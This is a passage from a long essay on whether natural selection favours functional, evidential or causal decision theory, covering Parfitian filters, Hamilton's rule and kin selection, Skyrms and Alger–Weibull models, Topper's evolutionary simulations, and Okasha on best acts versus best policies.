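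A reader of Schwarz's post raised a different objection, that the family line in the example could never have started. Children made the father miserable, so he presumably had them because his own father had followed the same theory, and so on back through the generations. But the first follower's father must have followed some other rule, so the first follower could stay childless without putting his own existence in doubt. He would have done so, and none of his supposed descendants would exist. Schwarz replied that the link between father and son is only probable in his example, so nothing in it is impossible. He also saw no meaningful statistical sense in which followers of functional decision theory do better in the case.

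Schwarz is right that the case is possible, but the regress matters for anyone alive today. Yudkowsky and Soares published their theory in 2017, and its forerunners on LessWrong are only a few years older. A person who follows the theory now is almost certainly the first in her family to do so. Like the first follower, she has no reason to make herself miserable.

The argument could in principle become stronger over time. One commenter pointed out that if many generations had children because they accepted HonoreDB's reasoning, their descendants might have some reason to accept it too, though the first generations would have had to accept it by mistake. Even then, the argument would be stronger because earlier people had actually reasoned this way, and selection alone could not make that true.

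A parent can resemble Prometheus much more closely than selection does. Katsaris imagined a woman who has a child only because she is 99.9 per cent certain that it will support the Boston Celtics, and thought it would be insane for the child to support them in order to have existed. HonoreDB said in hindsight that this kind of example might have been a better choice than Azathoth. One reply is that children should refuse as a group, because parents would have no reason to make demands they knew would fail. This works on parents because they can change their plans, but it cannot deter selection.

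### What each rule recommends

The choice in Prometheus's game depends on how he made his guess, so the table separates a Prometheus who models the adult's reasoning from one who only looks for a gene. The table assumes that the player values having existed and is not a simulation.

| Rule | Prometheus models her reasoning | Prometheus looks for a gene | Azathoth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | takes both | takes both | no extra reason to have children |
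| Evidential | takes both | takes both | no extra reason |
| Functional | takes only B | takes both | no extra reason, unless her ancestors reasoned as she does |
| Updateless | takes only B | takes both | no extra reason, unless her ancestors reasoned as she does |

The last row follows Dai's version of updateless decision theory, which counts only runs and predictions of the agent's own program. An agent could instead refuse to update and choose the policy that would be the best news. She would take one box even from a Prometheus who only looks for a gene, because a policy of one-boxing is evidence that she carries it. She would also have some reason to have children, because this is evidence that she carries genes that helped her ancestors reproduce.

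That reason might be very weak. Suppose she values existing at $1,000,000, and her chance of having existed is 50.1 per cent if her policy is to have children and 50 per cent if it is to stay childless. She would then give up at most about $2,000 for the sake of having existed. The percentages are invented, but the example shows why HonoreDB's "sacrifices" could be tiny even for someone who accepts the whole argument.

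### Explaining a disposition and having a reason

HonoreDB imagines a person asking why she exists and being told, "Because you're going to have lots of children." One commenter pointed out that a "why" question can be about what something is for or about which events led to it. In the second sense, she exists because her ancestors had children, and that remains true even if she has none.

Natural selection can explain why most people want children, or why most parents look after them, without giving anyone a reason to do either. Similarly, auditions explain why a choir's members can sing, but they don't give a member a reason to start singing on the bus home. The blogger omnizoid makes a similar point about Newcomb's problem in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, holding that a decision theory should tell us which act is rational, not what kind of agent it would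 be good to be.

Functional decision theorists reject this sharp separation because they think a good disposition can make the matching act rational. But they think this happens only when the filter responds to the reasoning that produces the act, as Newcomb's Predictor does and the lesion does not. So they can agree with omnizoid about Azathoth while disagreeing about Newcomb's problem.

This is a problem for Barta's account of parental care. He may be right that caring parents are common because uncaring lines died out. To show that a parent has an acausal reason to care, he would also need a link between her reasoning and the care she received, and a shared gene does not provide one.

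The distinction also leaves people's existing reasons intact. Learning that selection favoured parents who loved their children doesn't show that a father is wrong to love his, any more than learning why people have eyes shows that they are wrong about what they see. One commenter on HonoreDB's essay suggested that a good person who thinks the world needs more good people might try to raise some. That is an ordinary causal reason, and it would be equally good whether natural selection or Prometheus had made her.

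## When does selection favour cooperation between similar individuals?

Perplexed, a commenter on Barta's post, could not at first see why parental care needed Omega to explain it. Biologists since Darwin had taken it for granted that animals look after their young, because an animal without descendants adds nothing to later generations. Perplexed then thought of a parallel in the work of the biologist William Hamilton, who showed in 1964 that selection can also favour help for siblings, cousins and nieces. Biologists came to treat parental care as one case of his more general theory, now called kin selection. Perplexed urged anyone who promoted updateless decision theory or its relatives to study kin selection, and thought that Omega's lessons might even fit into ordinary decision theory if it used a quantity called "inclusive utility".

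If kin selection already explains why animals make sacrifices that bring them nothing, it may do so without anything that resembles Omega.

### Hamilton's rule

Suppose a gene makes an animal help another, at a cost to itself of *c* offspring and a benefit to the recipient of *b* offspring. The helper leaves fewer offspring than it could have, so the gene looks doomed. But the recipient may carry the same gene, in which case some of the extra offspring will carry it too. Under Hamilton's rule, the gene spreads when

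*rb* > *c*,

where *r* is the relatedness of the two animals. It is one half for full siblings and for a parent and its offspring, and one quarter for a grandparent and a grandchild. If an animal gives up one offspring so that a full sister can raise three more, *rb* is 1.5 and the gene spreads. If the recipient is a grandchild, *rb* is only 0.75 and the gene declines.

Hamilton also defined an animal's inclusive fitness as the number of offspring it has, minus those it owes to help from others, plus its relatedness to others times the number of offspring they owe to its help. Suppose a bird raises two chicks, one of which survived only because a neighbour fed it, and her help lets her full sister raise three extra chicks. Her inclusive fitness is 2 − 1 + (3 × 0.5), or 2.5.

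In *Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour*, Okasha and Martens (2016) distinguish Hamilton's rule, which concerns which genes spread, from his further claim that evolved animals will behave as if they were trying to maximise their inclusive fitness. This claim can be false even where a version of the rule is true.

Early work on kin selection calculated *r* from family trees. Okasha and Martens use a statistical definition that applies more widely. If the helpers are cooperators and everyone else is a defector, then

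*r* = Pr(partner cooperates, given that the actor cooperates) − Pr(partner cooperates, given that the actor defects).

This measures assortment, or how much more often bearers of a trait meet each other than they would by chance. It is 0 if animals meet at random and 1 if they meet only their own type. Kinship is one of several sources of assortment. Hamilton pointed out in 1975 that cooperators might also recognise each other, or a gene for cooperating might happen to make its bearers prefer the same habitat.

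### A one-shot prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two animals meet once. An animal that cooperates has one fewer offspring, and its partner has three more. The table shows how each combination of choices changes the number of offspring for the animal choosing the row.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | +2 | −1 |
| Defect | +3 | 0 |

Whatever the partner does, a defector does better by one offspring. Defecting dominates cooperating, just as taking both boxes dominates taking one.

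Now let a fraction *r* of the animals meet a partner of their own type, perhaps because they stay near their littermates, while the rest meet partners at random. If cooperators make up a share *p* of the population, a cooperator's partner cooperates with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)*p*, and a defector's partner cooperates with probability (1 − *r*)*p*. On average, then,

- a cooperator gains 3[*r* + (1 − *r*)*p*] − 1, and
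- a defector gains 3(1 − *r*)*p*.

The difference is 3*r* − 1, which does not depend on the share of cooperators, so cooperators out-reproduce defectors whenever 3*r* exceeds 1. This is Hamilton's rule with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1. The next table gives the averages when one animal in ten is a cooperator.

| Assortment *r* | Cooperator's average gain | Defector's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.70 | 0.30 |
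| 0.2 | −0.16 | 0.24 |
| 1/3 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 |

If every animal would otherwise leave two offspring, and offspring copy their parent exactly, then with *r* at one half the cooperators grow from 10 per cent of the population to 12 per cent in one generation, and are in the majority after 12 generations.

This result assumes that the act affects only the two partners and that *r* stays the same as the population changes, assumptions that Okasha and Martens state for their own version of the model. Neither assumption is always true. If sisters settle close together and compete for a few nesting sites, one sister's extra offspring may displace another's, which reduces the benefit of helping.

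### Fitness as an evidential average

In the table's fourth row, cooperators do better on average although each of them would have had one more offspring by defecting against the same partner. The philosopher Brian Skyrms noticed that Newcomb's problem has the same pattern. In *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (1994), he compared how biologists average fitness with how decision theorists average the value of an act.

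One way of averaging, which goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, uses the same probabilities for the states of the world to evaluate every act. Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the classic statement of evidential decision theory, instead uses the probability of each state given the act. The two methods give the same answer if animals pair at random, but they can disagree when there is assortment, and then Jeffrey's gives the correct fitness.

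In the example with *r* at one half and one cooperator in ten, Savage's method uses a 10 per cent chance of a cooperative partner for both types, so cooperating is worth −0.7 and defecting 0.3. Jeffrey's method uses 55 per cent for cooperators and 5 per cent for defectors, so cooperating is worth 0.65 and defecting 0.15. Jeffrey's values are the extra offspring that the two types actually leave on average, so they determine which type spreads. Selection can therefore favour a strategy that a causal decision theorist would reject as dominated.

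In *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and “The Logic of Decision”*, Skyrms (2002) derives Hamilton's rule from this difference. Replacing Savage's average with Jeffrey's raises the cooperators' average by 1.35 offspring and lowers the defectors' by 0.15. Together, these changes favour cooperators by 1.5 offspring, which equals *rb* and exceeds the cost of 1. Skyrms notes that when assortment is perfect, individuals are treated as they treat others.

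Jeffrey later added a test to his theory because he wanted it to respect dominance in cases like Newcomb's. An option is ratifiable if it still looks best to someone who supposes she has decided on it. Skyrms adapts this test to populations by asking whether a strategy still does best when nearly everyone follows it. With *r* at one half, cooperation passes because, when nearly everyone cooperates, a cooperator gains 2 and a rare defector gains 1.5. Defection fails because a rare cooperator among defectors gains 0.5, while the defectors gain nothing.

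The animals don't need beliefs about one another for this to work. The probabilities are frequencies in the population, and a biologist calculates the averages.

### Where imagining a rational animal misleads

Biologists often use what Sober (1998), in *Three Differences between Deliberation and Evolution*, calls the heuristic of personification, which says that a trait will evolve if and only if a rational individual seeking to maximise its fitness would choose it. The heuristic works well for thick fur in a cold climate, but it can fail in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with assortment. A rational individual who reasons by dominance defects at every value of *r*, whereas selection favours cooperators once 3*r* exceeds 1.

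Sober recognised that this conclusion depends on the dominance principle, which some decision theorists reject because of Newcomb's problem, so he stated it conditionally. If the imagined animal follows Jeffrey's rule and knows how its own type correlates with its partner's, it will cooperate when 3*r* exceeds 1, and the heuristic gives the right answer.

This repair has a weakness, because the 55 per cent figure describes only animals that have inherited the cooperative type. If an animal of the defecting type cooperates once, its partner still cooperates only 5 per cent of the time, so its expected payoff is 0.15 − 1, or −0.85, compared with the cooperators' average of 0.65. Cooperating once doesn't change its type, just as quitting doesn't cure the smoker's lesion. As in the tickle defence, an evidential decision theorist who knew which type she had inherited would learn nothing from her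 choice, so she would defect. Jeffrey's formula correctly describes how types fare against each other, but an individual who follows it will cooperate only while she regards her own choice as evidence of her type.

Another repair changes what the animal wants and leaves its reasoning alone. Suppose it values its partner's gains at *r* times its own. With *r* at one half, the first table becomes:

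| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0.5 |
| Defect | 2.5 | 0 |

Cooperating is now better by 0.5 whatever the partner does, so an ordinary causal decision theorist with these values cooperates. Okasha and Martens prove the general result using Nash equilibria, which are pairs of strategies that are each a best reply to the other. If the effects of cooperating simply add up, mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium among players with these values exactly when *rb* exceeds *c*. The imagined animal can therefore reason by dominance, provided that it cares enough about its relatives.

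### Two ways to do the same sum

Biologists can calculate the effects of cooperation in two ways. In the direct-fitness method, they count what an animal receives. If *r* is one half and one animal in ten cooperates, cooperators receive an average of 1.65 offspring from their partners and defectors receive 0.15. Cooperators therefore receive 1.5 more, but they lose one offspring by cooperating, so their net advantage is 0.5. In the inclusive-fitness method, biologists count the effects of an animal's own actions. A cooperator loses one offspring and gives its partner three, which count for half because *r* is one half, so the net gain is again 0.5.

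Skyrms treats the two methods as different ways to calculate the same value. If all cooperators behave alike, the good that an average cooperator does for others of her kind must equal the good they do for her. In *Hamilton Meets Causal Decision Theory*, Martens (2019) accepts that the methods are mathematically equivalent, but argues that the direct-fitness method is ambiguous about what causes what and that only inclusive fitness properly separates the causes of altruism's spread. He likens the structure of inclusive fitness to that of causal decision theory.

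In the direct-fitness sum, a cooperator has 1.5 extra offspring because partners tend to be of the same type. Her cooperation did not cause her partner to help her, although the sum can make it look that way. The inclusive-fitness sum includes only the effects of the cooperator's own act, with any gain to her partner weighted by *r*.

This matters for Barta's claim that such sacrifices reveal a sensitivity to acausal means-end links. On Martens's reading, a cooperator causes every effect that the calculation credits to her, and most of those effects fall on others, so the calculation includes no link from her act to a benefit she has already received. Barta can still correctly answer that a purely self-interested animal would have no causal reason to cooperate, but Hamilton's rule is not about the animal's self-interest.

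### When cooperators do better together

The sums so far assume that a cooperator's help is worth the same to everyone, but it is often worth more to some than to others. Two animals that hunt together, for example, may catch prey that neither could catch with an idle partner. Suppose that when two cooperators meet, each gets 3 offspring instead of 2, and that *r* is 0.2. The advantage of cooperating is then 0.8*p* − 0.2, so cooperators spread if they make up more than a quarter of the population and die out if they make up less.

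Whether Hamilton's rule still holds depends on the version. *Kin Selection and Its Critics* (Birch and Okasha, 2015) distinguishes a general version that is always true, an approximate one that assumes weak selection, and a special one that needs other restrictive assumptions. In the general version, *b* and *c* are average effects that biologists estimate statistically from the whole population. For the hunters, this gives a cost of 0.77 and a benefit of 3.23 when one animal in ten cooperates, and a cost of 0.5 and a benefit of 3.5 when half do. Both pairs of figures correctly show whether cooperators are spreading. But the "cost" of the same act falls by about a third only because more animals cooperate, so it does not measure the effect of a single act.

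The claim that animals behave as if maximising inclusive fitness faces a more serious problem. If each hunter values its partner's gains at a fifth of its own and expects its partner to cooperate with probability *p*, it will cooperate only if *p* is above one third. So when *p* is between a quarter and a third, selection spreads cooperation even though an animal with these values would defect.

Skyrms gives a starker example with clones, which always meet their own type. Two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 2 each, so cooperation takes over. The simplest recipe for clones, which adds the partner's whole payoff to one's own, misses this because it also considers mixed pairs, which never occur. In a mixed pair, the cooperator would get 1 and the defector 7, so the recipe gives each of them 8. It gives 6 to each of two cooperators and 4 to each of two defectors. Doing the opposite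 of one's partner therefore looks best, which suggests a population in which both types persist.

Okasha and Martens show that a formula from the biologist Alan Grafen (1979) succeeds where inclusive fitness fails in their model. An animal's utility is

*r* × (its payoff if its partner did the same) + (1 − *r*) × (its payoff given what its partner actually does).

For the hunters, this puts the turning point at one quarter. For the clones, *r* is 1, so only the comparison between 3 and 2 matters. Okasha and Martens leave open whether the formula also works in more complicated cases, such as those with several partners at once.

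### Homo moralis

Two economists, Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull, reached the same formula from a different starting point. In the models so far, genes fix what an animal does. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, let evolution shape what people want, and the people then choose rationally. Their model makes these assumptions:

- People from a large population meet in pairs. Both members of a pair have the same options, and each receives a material payoff that depends on what the two of them do.
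- Each person does what is best by her own preferences, which may differ from her material payoff. Evolution, however, responds only to the payoffs.
- Nobody can observe her partner's preferences.
- Matching may be assortative, so that people with a given kind of preference meet each other more often than chance would have it.

A preference is evolutionarily stable if people who hold it earn more than any small group with a rival preference, whichever equilibrium the two groups settle into.

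Alger and Weibull prove that a mixture of selfishness and morality is stable. People with such preferences, whom they call *homo moralis*, give some weight to their own payoff and some to doing what would give the best payoff if everyone did the same. The stable weight on this moral goal equals the degree of assortment, measured when the rival group is very small. People care only about their own payoff when there is no assortment (*homo oeconomicus*) and only about the moral goal when assortment is perfect (*homo kantiensis*, after Immanuel Kant).

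To see why the two numbers should match, suppose a few mutants in a settled population behave in some new way. A mutant meets another mutant with a probability of about *r*, and then gets the payoff for two people who both behave that way. Otherwise she meets an ordinary resident, so Grafen's formula gives her average payoff. The residents already choose the behaviour that scores highest by this formula, so no mutant can do better. In the prisoner's dilemma with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, a person with moral weight *r* cooperates when 3*r* exceeds 1, so the stable preference leads to the behaviour that Hamilton's rule predicts.

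*Homo moralis* can act differently from an altruist. Suppose two people are walking home in the dark, and one lamp is enough to light the path for both. The light is worth 3 to each of them, and carrying a lamp reduces the carrier's payoff by 1. One person knows that the other is already carrying a lamp. If she is an altruist who cares half as much about her companion as about herself, she leaves hers at home, because a second lamp would lower her payoff and help nobody. If she instead puts half her weight on the moral goal, she brings it. Her score is 2 if she brings the lamp and 1.5 if she doesn't, which is the average of the 3 she would actually get and the 0 both would get if nobody brought one.

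*Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* gives a counterexample to the theorem and a possible repair. Even the repaired result fails if people can randomise or coordinate on equilibria in which the two partners behave differently. If people can randomise, any stable preference leads to the same behaviour as some form of ordinary altruism. The walk home suggests why coordination could matter. Two altruists who can settle which of them brings the lamp get 2 and 3, an average of 2.5, whereas two people who both follow the moral goal bring two lamps and get 2 each. This criticism weakens the claim that concern for others must take a Kantian form more than it weakens the link between assortment and that concern.

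### Do the models need a Predictor?

None of these models contains a Predictor. In the prisoner's dilemma, neither animal knows anything about the other before it acts. Alger and Weibull assume that people can't read each other's minds, so the people in their model are opaque, unlike Parfit's transparent traveller, but some of them still evolve to cooperate. For cooperation to evolve, it is enough that cooperators meet other cooperators more often than defectors do.

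A Predictor, however, can produce the same correlation. In Newcomb's problem, a Predictor that is 99 per cent accurate fills the box for 99 per cent of one-boxers and 1 per cent of two-boxers. The difference, 0.98, corresponds to *r*. One-boxers do better on average if *r* × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, which is Hamilton's rule with a million as the benefit and a thousand as the cost. This holds when *r* exceeds 0.001, or equivalently when the Predictor is more than 50.05 per cent accurate.

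So Perplexed was right that kin selection explains much of what Barta's filter explains, and it explains parental care more simply. In Hamilton's version, it matters whether the chicks a hen feeds are likely to carry the tendency to feed chicks, but not whether she was fed as a chick herself, as it does in Barta's. Hamilton's rule therefore applies even to the first caring parent in a species, which Barta's filter could not explain. About half her chicks inherit the new tendency, so if the benefit is large enough, the tendency begins to spread with her.

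Kinship gives relatives this correlation without their having to judge one another. Strangers who meet at random have an *r* of zero, and a cooperator among them leaves one fewer offspring than a defector on average. For cooperation to spread among strangers in a single encounter, something has to bring cooperators together, such as an ability to tell them apart from defectors, which is closer to what the driver does when he looks at the traveller's face.

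## Which decision theory would natural selection favour?

Readers of Barta's post complained that he never named a decision theory that would pass his filters. Barta answered that he meant a class of theories, those that give acausal links the same weight as causal ones. One commenter thought this was close to a tautology, because a Parfitian filter by definition tends to remove theories that give acausal links no weight. A more informative answer requires knowing what tests organisms face and where those tests come from.

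### The stranded robot

Another commenter on the post replaced the hitchhiker with a robot that breaks down in the desert. A passing motorist looks up its specifications to see whether this model pays its rescuers. If it doesn't, he drives on, and the robot's designer may build the next one differently.

The motorist is a Predictor because he reads the robot's program and helps only if the program will lead the robot to pay. The designer plays the role of natural selection. She learns which models came home and changes the mix of robots that set out next time, but she doesn't examine any robot in the desert.

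A designer who always copies her most profitable robot will build different robots depending on whether motorists check a stranded robot's specifications before rescuing it. If motorists rescue every robot without checking, robots that pay come home with $1,000 less than robots that refuse, and the designer will soon build only robots that refuse. If motorists check and rescue only those that will pay, the robots that refuse never come home, so she will build robots that pay.

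In Barta's account of parental care, natural selection is both the agent's designer and the Predictor. His more modest claim about shrewd neighbours, in which selection is only the designer, is easier to test because a programmer can supply the Predictor and watch what happens.

### Three games in a simulated population

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) reports such a test, run on a computer. Agents with different decision rules play a game many times. In each generation, the program copies 1 per cent of the agents, favouring high scorers, deletes 1 per cent, favouring low scorers, and gives 0.1 per cent a new type at random.

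The first game is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 7 points each and two defectors get 4. If only one player defects, that player gets 10 and the other gets 1. The population has 10,000 agents, divided equally among three types:

- Defectors always defect. They stand in for causal decision theorists, who would defect here whatever they knew about the other player.
- Cooperators always cooperate.
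- Functional agents follow functional decision theory.

Before playing, each agent receives a signal of its opponent's type, which is right 90 per cent of the time. Only the functional agents use it. A functional agent assumes that any other functional agent who receives the same signal will make the same choice. If the signal indicates another functional agent, cooperating is worth 6.16 points on average and defecting 4.3, so it cooperates. It defects on the other two signals because they indicate players who always do the same thing, whatever it chooses.

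The table shows the average scores in the first generation.

| | Against a defector | Against a cooperator | Against a functional agent | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional agent | 3.85 | 9.85 | 6.70 | 6.8 |
| Defector | 4.00 | 10.00 | 4.30 | 6.1 |
| Cooperator | 1.00 | 7.00 | 1.30 | 3.1 |

Functional agents do slightly worse than defectors against the other two types, because they sometimes mistake an opponent for one of their own. They more than make up for it when they meet each other. Topper ran this population for 750 generations, with 100 random pairings in each, and reports that functional agents tend to dominate.

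They also did well with six sets of random payoffs, each run for 1,000 generations. Weakening the signal had a larger effect. At an accuracy of 60 per cent or below, cooperating was never worthwhile for functional agents, so they behaved like defectors and spread no faster. They began to have an advantage at about 65 per cent.

In another run, defectors started as a large majority. Functional agents still dominated after 1,500 generations, but only with mutation. When Topper turned mutation off, the ratio stayed at around nine defectors to one functional agent. Each mutant takes one of the three types at random, so mutation alone pushes every type towards a third of the population. Over 1,500 generations, it would raise a type from 10 per cent to about 28 per cent, regardless of its scores.

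The run without mutation is hard to reconcile with the paper's formulas. If functional agents make up a tenth of the population and everyone else defects, a 90 per cent signal is good enough for functional agents to cooperate with each other. They would then average 4.14 points, compared with 4.03 for the defectors, so they should spread slowly even without mutation. The program may differ in some detail from the published description.

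The second game is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, which Topper treats as equivalent to Parfit's hitchhiker. Each of 3,000 agents, half following causal decision theory and half following functional decision theory, faces a Predictor that is 99 per cent accurate. Box A holds 1,000 points, and box B holds 10,000 when it is full. An agent who finds box B empty can still take the 1,000 points in box A.

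Functional agents leave box A when both boxes are full, and can expect 0.99 × 10,000 + 0.01 × 1,000, or 9,910 points. Causal agents take both, and can expect 0.01 × 11,000 + 0.99 × 1,000, or 1,100 points. Functional agents took over so quickly that after 200 generations, even a population that began with only causal agents looked much the same as populations that started differently.

With random payoffs and a random accuracy above 50 per cent, functional agents took over in three of six runs. The lowest Predictor accuracy in those three runs was 68.9 per cent. If *p* is the Predictor's accuracy, leaving box A behind is better only when box A is worth less than 2 − 1/*p* times as much as a full box B. At 60 per cent accuracy, for example, box A must be worth less than a third as much. When it is worth more, functional agents take both boxes too, and neither type has an advantage.

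In the third game, players guess a number from 0 to 100, and those who come closest to two thirds of the average guess are rewarded. A third of the 10,000 agents guess at random, so their guesses average 50. Functional agents assume that all functional agents will guess alike, and include that shared guess in the average. Topper's causal agents leave other causal agents out of their calculation.

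In the first round, this leads causal agents to guess 23.68 and functional agents 21.05. The average is 31.58, two thirds of which is 21.05, so the functional agents are exactly right. An agent's score is one divided by its error, capped at 1,000, so the causal agents score about 0.4 and the functional agents up to 1,000.

The population settles at about 78 per cent functional agents and 22 per cent causal agents, even if causal agents start as 80 per cent of it. Causal agents survive because, once the random guessers are gone, both remaining types guess zero and score the same.

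### How much does the Predictor decide?

The payoffs in the simulated Newcomb's problem determine which type of agent replaces the other, and the simulation shows how fast. An agent that gets 9,910 points will outbreed one that gets 1,100, and that gap exists because the programmer included a Predictor. Topper hopes the simulation will help dissolve the philosophical dispute by showing the advantage of being willing to pay. But causal decision theorists such as Joyce already accept that one-boxers get richer, so a population of one-boxers doesn't show that their theory is wrong.

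The simulation also doesn't show that selection favours functional decision theory as a way of thinking. An agent with a fixed habit of leaving box A behind would spread just as fast as one that reasoned its way to the same choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, a simple rule of cooperating on the right signal would have given the same first-generation scores.

Reasoning does have one advantage over habit. If only 2 per cent of agents recognised and cooperated with each other while the rest defected, the cooperators would lose more from mistaken signals than they gained from cooperating, averaging 3.91 points against the defectors' 4.01. A functional agent knows how rare its type is, so it defects until cooperating would score higher. Selection could therefore favour functional decision theory over a fixed rule if conditions changed often enough for this advantage to outweigh the effort of reasoning,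 which the simulation leaves out.

The result of the guessing game depends on how Topper models causal reasoning. An agent who follows causal decision theory can still predict what others like her will guess, and economists ordinarily assume that players can do this. She only denies that her guess affects theirs, and in a population of 10,000 she is right. If the causal agents included each other in the average, both types would guess 20 in the first round, the target would be 20, and the functional agents' advantage would disappear. Topper acknowledges that the causal agents' behaviour is "perhaps rather shallow".

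Topper leaves evidential decision theorists out of all three games because of the theory's problems and its unpopularity, and a reader on LessWrong objected to the omission. They would have done as badly as the causal agents in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where they take both boxes, but would have tied with the functional agents in the standard version.

Evidential decision theorists would do worse than causal or functional ones in a problem called XOR blackmail. A house may have termites, which would cause $1,000,000 of damage. An honest and perfect Predictor writes to the owner asking for $1,000 only if either the house has termites or the owner will pay on receiving the letter, but not both. An evidential decision theorist who gets the letter pays, because paying would mean the house has no termites. A functional decision theorist refuses, because her policy doesn't affect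 whether the house has termites.

Suppose one house in a hundred has termites. Owners who would pay on receiving the letter and owners who wouldn't both lose an average of $10,000 to termites. Those who would pay also receive the letter whenever their houses are sound, and so lose another $990 on average. One reader defended paying, arguing that an owner who already has the letter should consider only the cases in which she receives it. But if people with less money had fewer children, payers would become rarer.

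Topper claims that functional agents can do better than causal ones in the simulated prisoner's dilemma but never worse. This need not hold for every test. For example, a Predictor might starve anyone who follows functional decision theory, whatever they do. Yudkowsky and Soares would call that test unfair and could reasonably exclude it from a debate about rationality, but natural selection works the same way whether or not a test is fair.

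### An argument from the direction of time

There is also an argument that natural selection would produce causal decision theorists. It comes from work on why causes precede their effects even though the basic laws of physics hardly distinguish past from future. *Modeling the Arrows of Time with Causal Multibaker Maps* (Ebtekar and Hutter, 2024) presents a toy universe in which this pattern emerges from rules that work equally well in reverse.

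Each object in this universe has a visible state and an endless row of hidden digits. At each event, the row shifts by one place, and a new digit acts like a die roll in determining the object's next visible state. The hidden digits start out random and independent of each other and of everything visible. Someone who sees only the visible states therefore observes chance events whose odds depend on local conditions.

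Suppose one object's value is stored in another object's memory because the first object wrote it there before wandering off at random. Viewed in reverse, the same history looks prearranged, since the first object wanders at random and yet arrives at exactly the value in the other's memory, without any contact between them.

In a LessWrong post about the article, one of its authors applied these ideas to decision-making. The argument goes roughly as follows:

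- An organism follows a deterministic algorithm that its genes encode.
- The earliest algorithms are fixed responses, such as "always do A" or "always do B", and selection favours whichever brings the higher reward.
- In a complex environment, there are too many situations for a list of fixed responses.
- A successful algorithm may instead imagine being an agent that does A in the present situation, work out the results, do the same for B, and then perform the act whose results it prefers.
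- Causes work forwards in time, so what the algorithm varies in imagination is the act and its effects, and not the past.

An organism that chooses this way follows causal decision theory. The author does not claim that causal decision theory is always best, and accepts that selection may well work against its followers where they face problems like Newcomb's. The author is also cautious about the article's toy universe, from which Ebtekar and Hutter draw no definite conclusions about the real one.

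This picture of time is compatible with a Predictor. Ebtekar and Hutter distinguish records, such as photographs, from calculations, such as weather forecasts. There can be no record of a future event, but a calculation based on the present can be about the future. Omega's prediction is such a calculation, based on the state of the traveller's brain in the desert.

The fourth step is the weakest, because its result depends on when the imagined agent's story begins. Suppose an organism standing in front of two full boxes imagines being an agent that takes both. If the story starts at that moment, taking both is $1,000 better. If it starts before the Predictor's examination, the imagined two-boxer will probably find box B empty. The article describes alternative acts as competing agents who respond differently to the same situation, which suggests the later start. But fitness depends on an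 organism's whole life. An agent that is likely to find box B empty leaves fewer offspring than a one-boxer, even if it would do better when both boxes are full.

Some forum users went further than the author's concession. In *help me understand how do multiverse acausal trades work*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant argued that causal decision theorists cannot cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, so selection removes them. Another thought this selection was already happening among nations and companies, because the dominant ones are partly transparent or bound by public rules, and trustworthy partners attract more trade.

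These replies depend on the relevant tests being common. A causal decision theorist cooperates when cheating would lose her future business, so successful companies with a good reputation are weak evidence against causal decision theory. She does worse only if others can predict what she will do and she cannot commit herself beforehand.

### Best acts and best policies

Okasha's *The Evolution of Bayesian Updating* shows when an organism can follow the best lifelong policy by choosing the best act each time. In its main example, an animal is looking for food where there may be a snake or a leopard. It can stay, climb a tree or flee, and the payoffs are numbers of offspring.

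| | No predator (probability 1/2) | Snake (1/3) | Leopard (1/6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Climb | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Flee | 6 | 1 | 2 |

The animal receives a reliable signal of whether it is safe, but an "unsafe" signal doesn't reveal which predator is near. If the signal is "safe", staying is best. If it is "unsafe", the chance of a snake is two thirds and the chance of a leopard is one third, so climbing yields an expected 8/3 offspring, fleeing 4/3 and staying none.

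An animal that picks the best act for each signal stays when the signal is safe, climbs when it is unsafe, and averages 6.33 offspring. One that flees from every unsafe signal to avoid the worst outcome averages 5.67, and one that ignores the signal averages 5.

Okasha proves that no policy can do better than choosing the act with the highest expected payoff for each signal. A policy's average payoff is the sum, over all signals, of each signal's frequency times the expected payoff of the act the policy prescribes for it. If the frequencies are fixed, changing the response to one signal changes only that signal's term, so the animal can get the largest total by making each term as large as possible.

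In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, we can treat the sight of a full or empty box B as a signal, but the frequency of each signal depends on the agent's policy. Taking both boxes is $1,000 better after either signal, so choosing act by act leads to two-boxing. But with a 99 per cent accurate Predictor, an agent with that policy sees a full box B 1 per cent of the time and gets $11,000 on average. An agent who would leave the $1,000 behind when box B is full sees a full box 99 per cent of the time and gets $990,010 on average, if it takes the $1,000 when box B is empty. Okasha's proof doesn't cover this case, and the paper sets aside the complications that causal decision theory raises.

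When an animal's dispositions do not affect how often it receives each signal, selection for the best policy gives the same result as selection for the best act. For example, an animal's disposition to climb a tree does not make snakes appear less often. In these conditions, an animal that considers only the effects of its acts does as well as it can, so selection does not favour replacing causal decision theory with anything more complicated.

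*The Evolution of Bayesian Updating* adds a qualification unrelated to Predictors. The average number of offspring is a good guide to what will spread only if the population is large and its members face separate risks. A harsh winter is a shared risk, because it affects them all at once. Suppose mild and harsh years are equally common, and that one type leaves two offspring every year while another leaves four in mild years and half an offspring in harsh ones. The second type has the higher average, 2.25. But after one mild year and one harsh year, its numbers have doubled, while the first type's have quadrupled.

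Under shared risks like these, the policy that spreads may not be the one with the best average outcome, even though there is no predictor. Selection can therefore favour policies that break the usual rules of rational choice without favouring functional decision theory.

### Revenge as an empty box

In another discussion on LessWrong, a commenter argued that evolution favours something like functional decision theory because it selects the best policy over a lifetime rather than the best act in each situation. Organisms do not need to reason about policies for this to happen. The commenter's example was revenge, in which someone sacrifices something they value just to get back at someone who has caused harm.

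The commenter compared revenge to seeing that box B is empty in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. A person can accept the loss and take the $1,000, or she can take only the empty box, which leaves her with nothing but makes Omega's prediction wrong. People refuse the $1,000 out of anger and spite towards Omega, not by thinking about what might have been.

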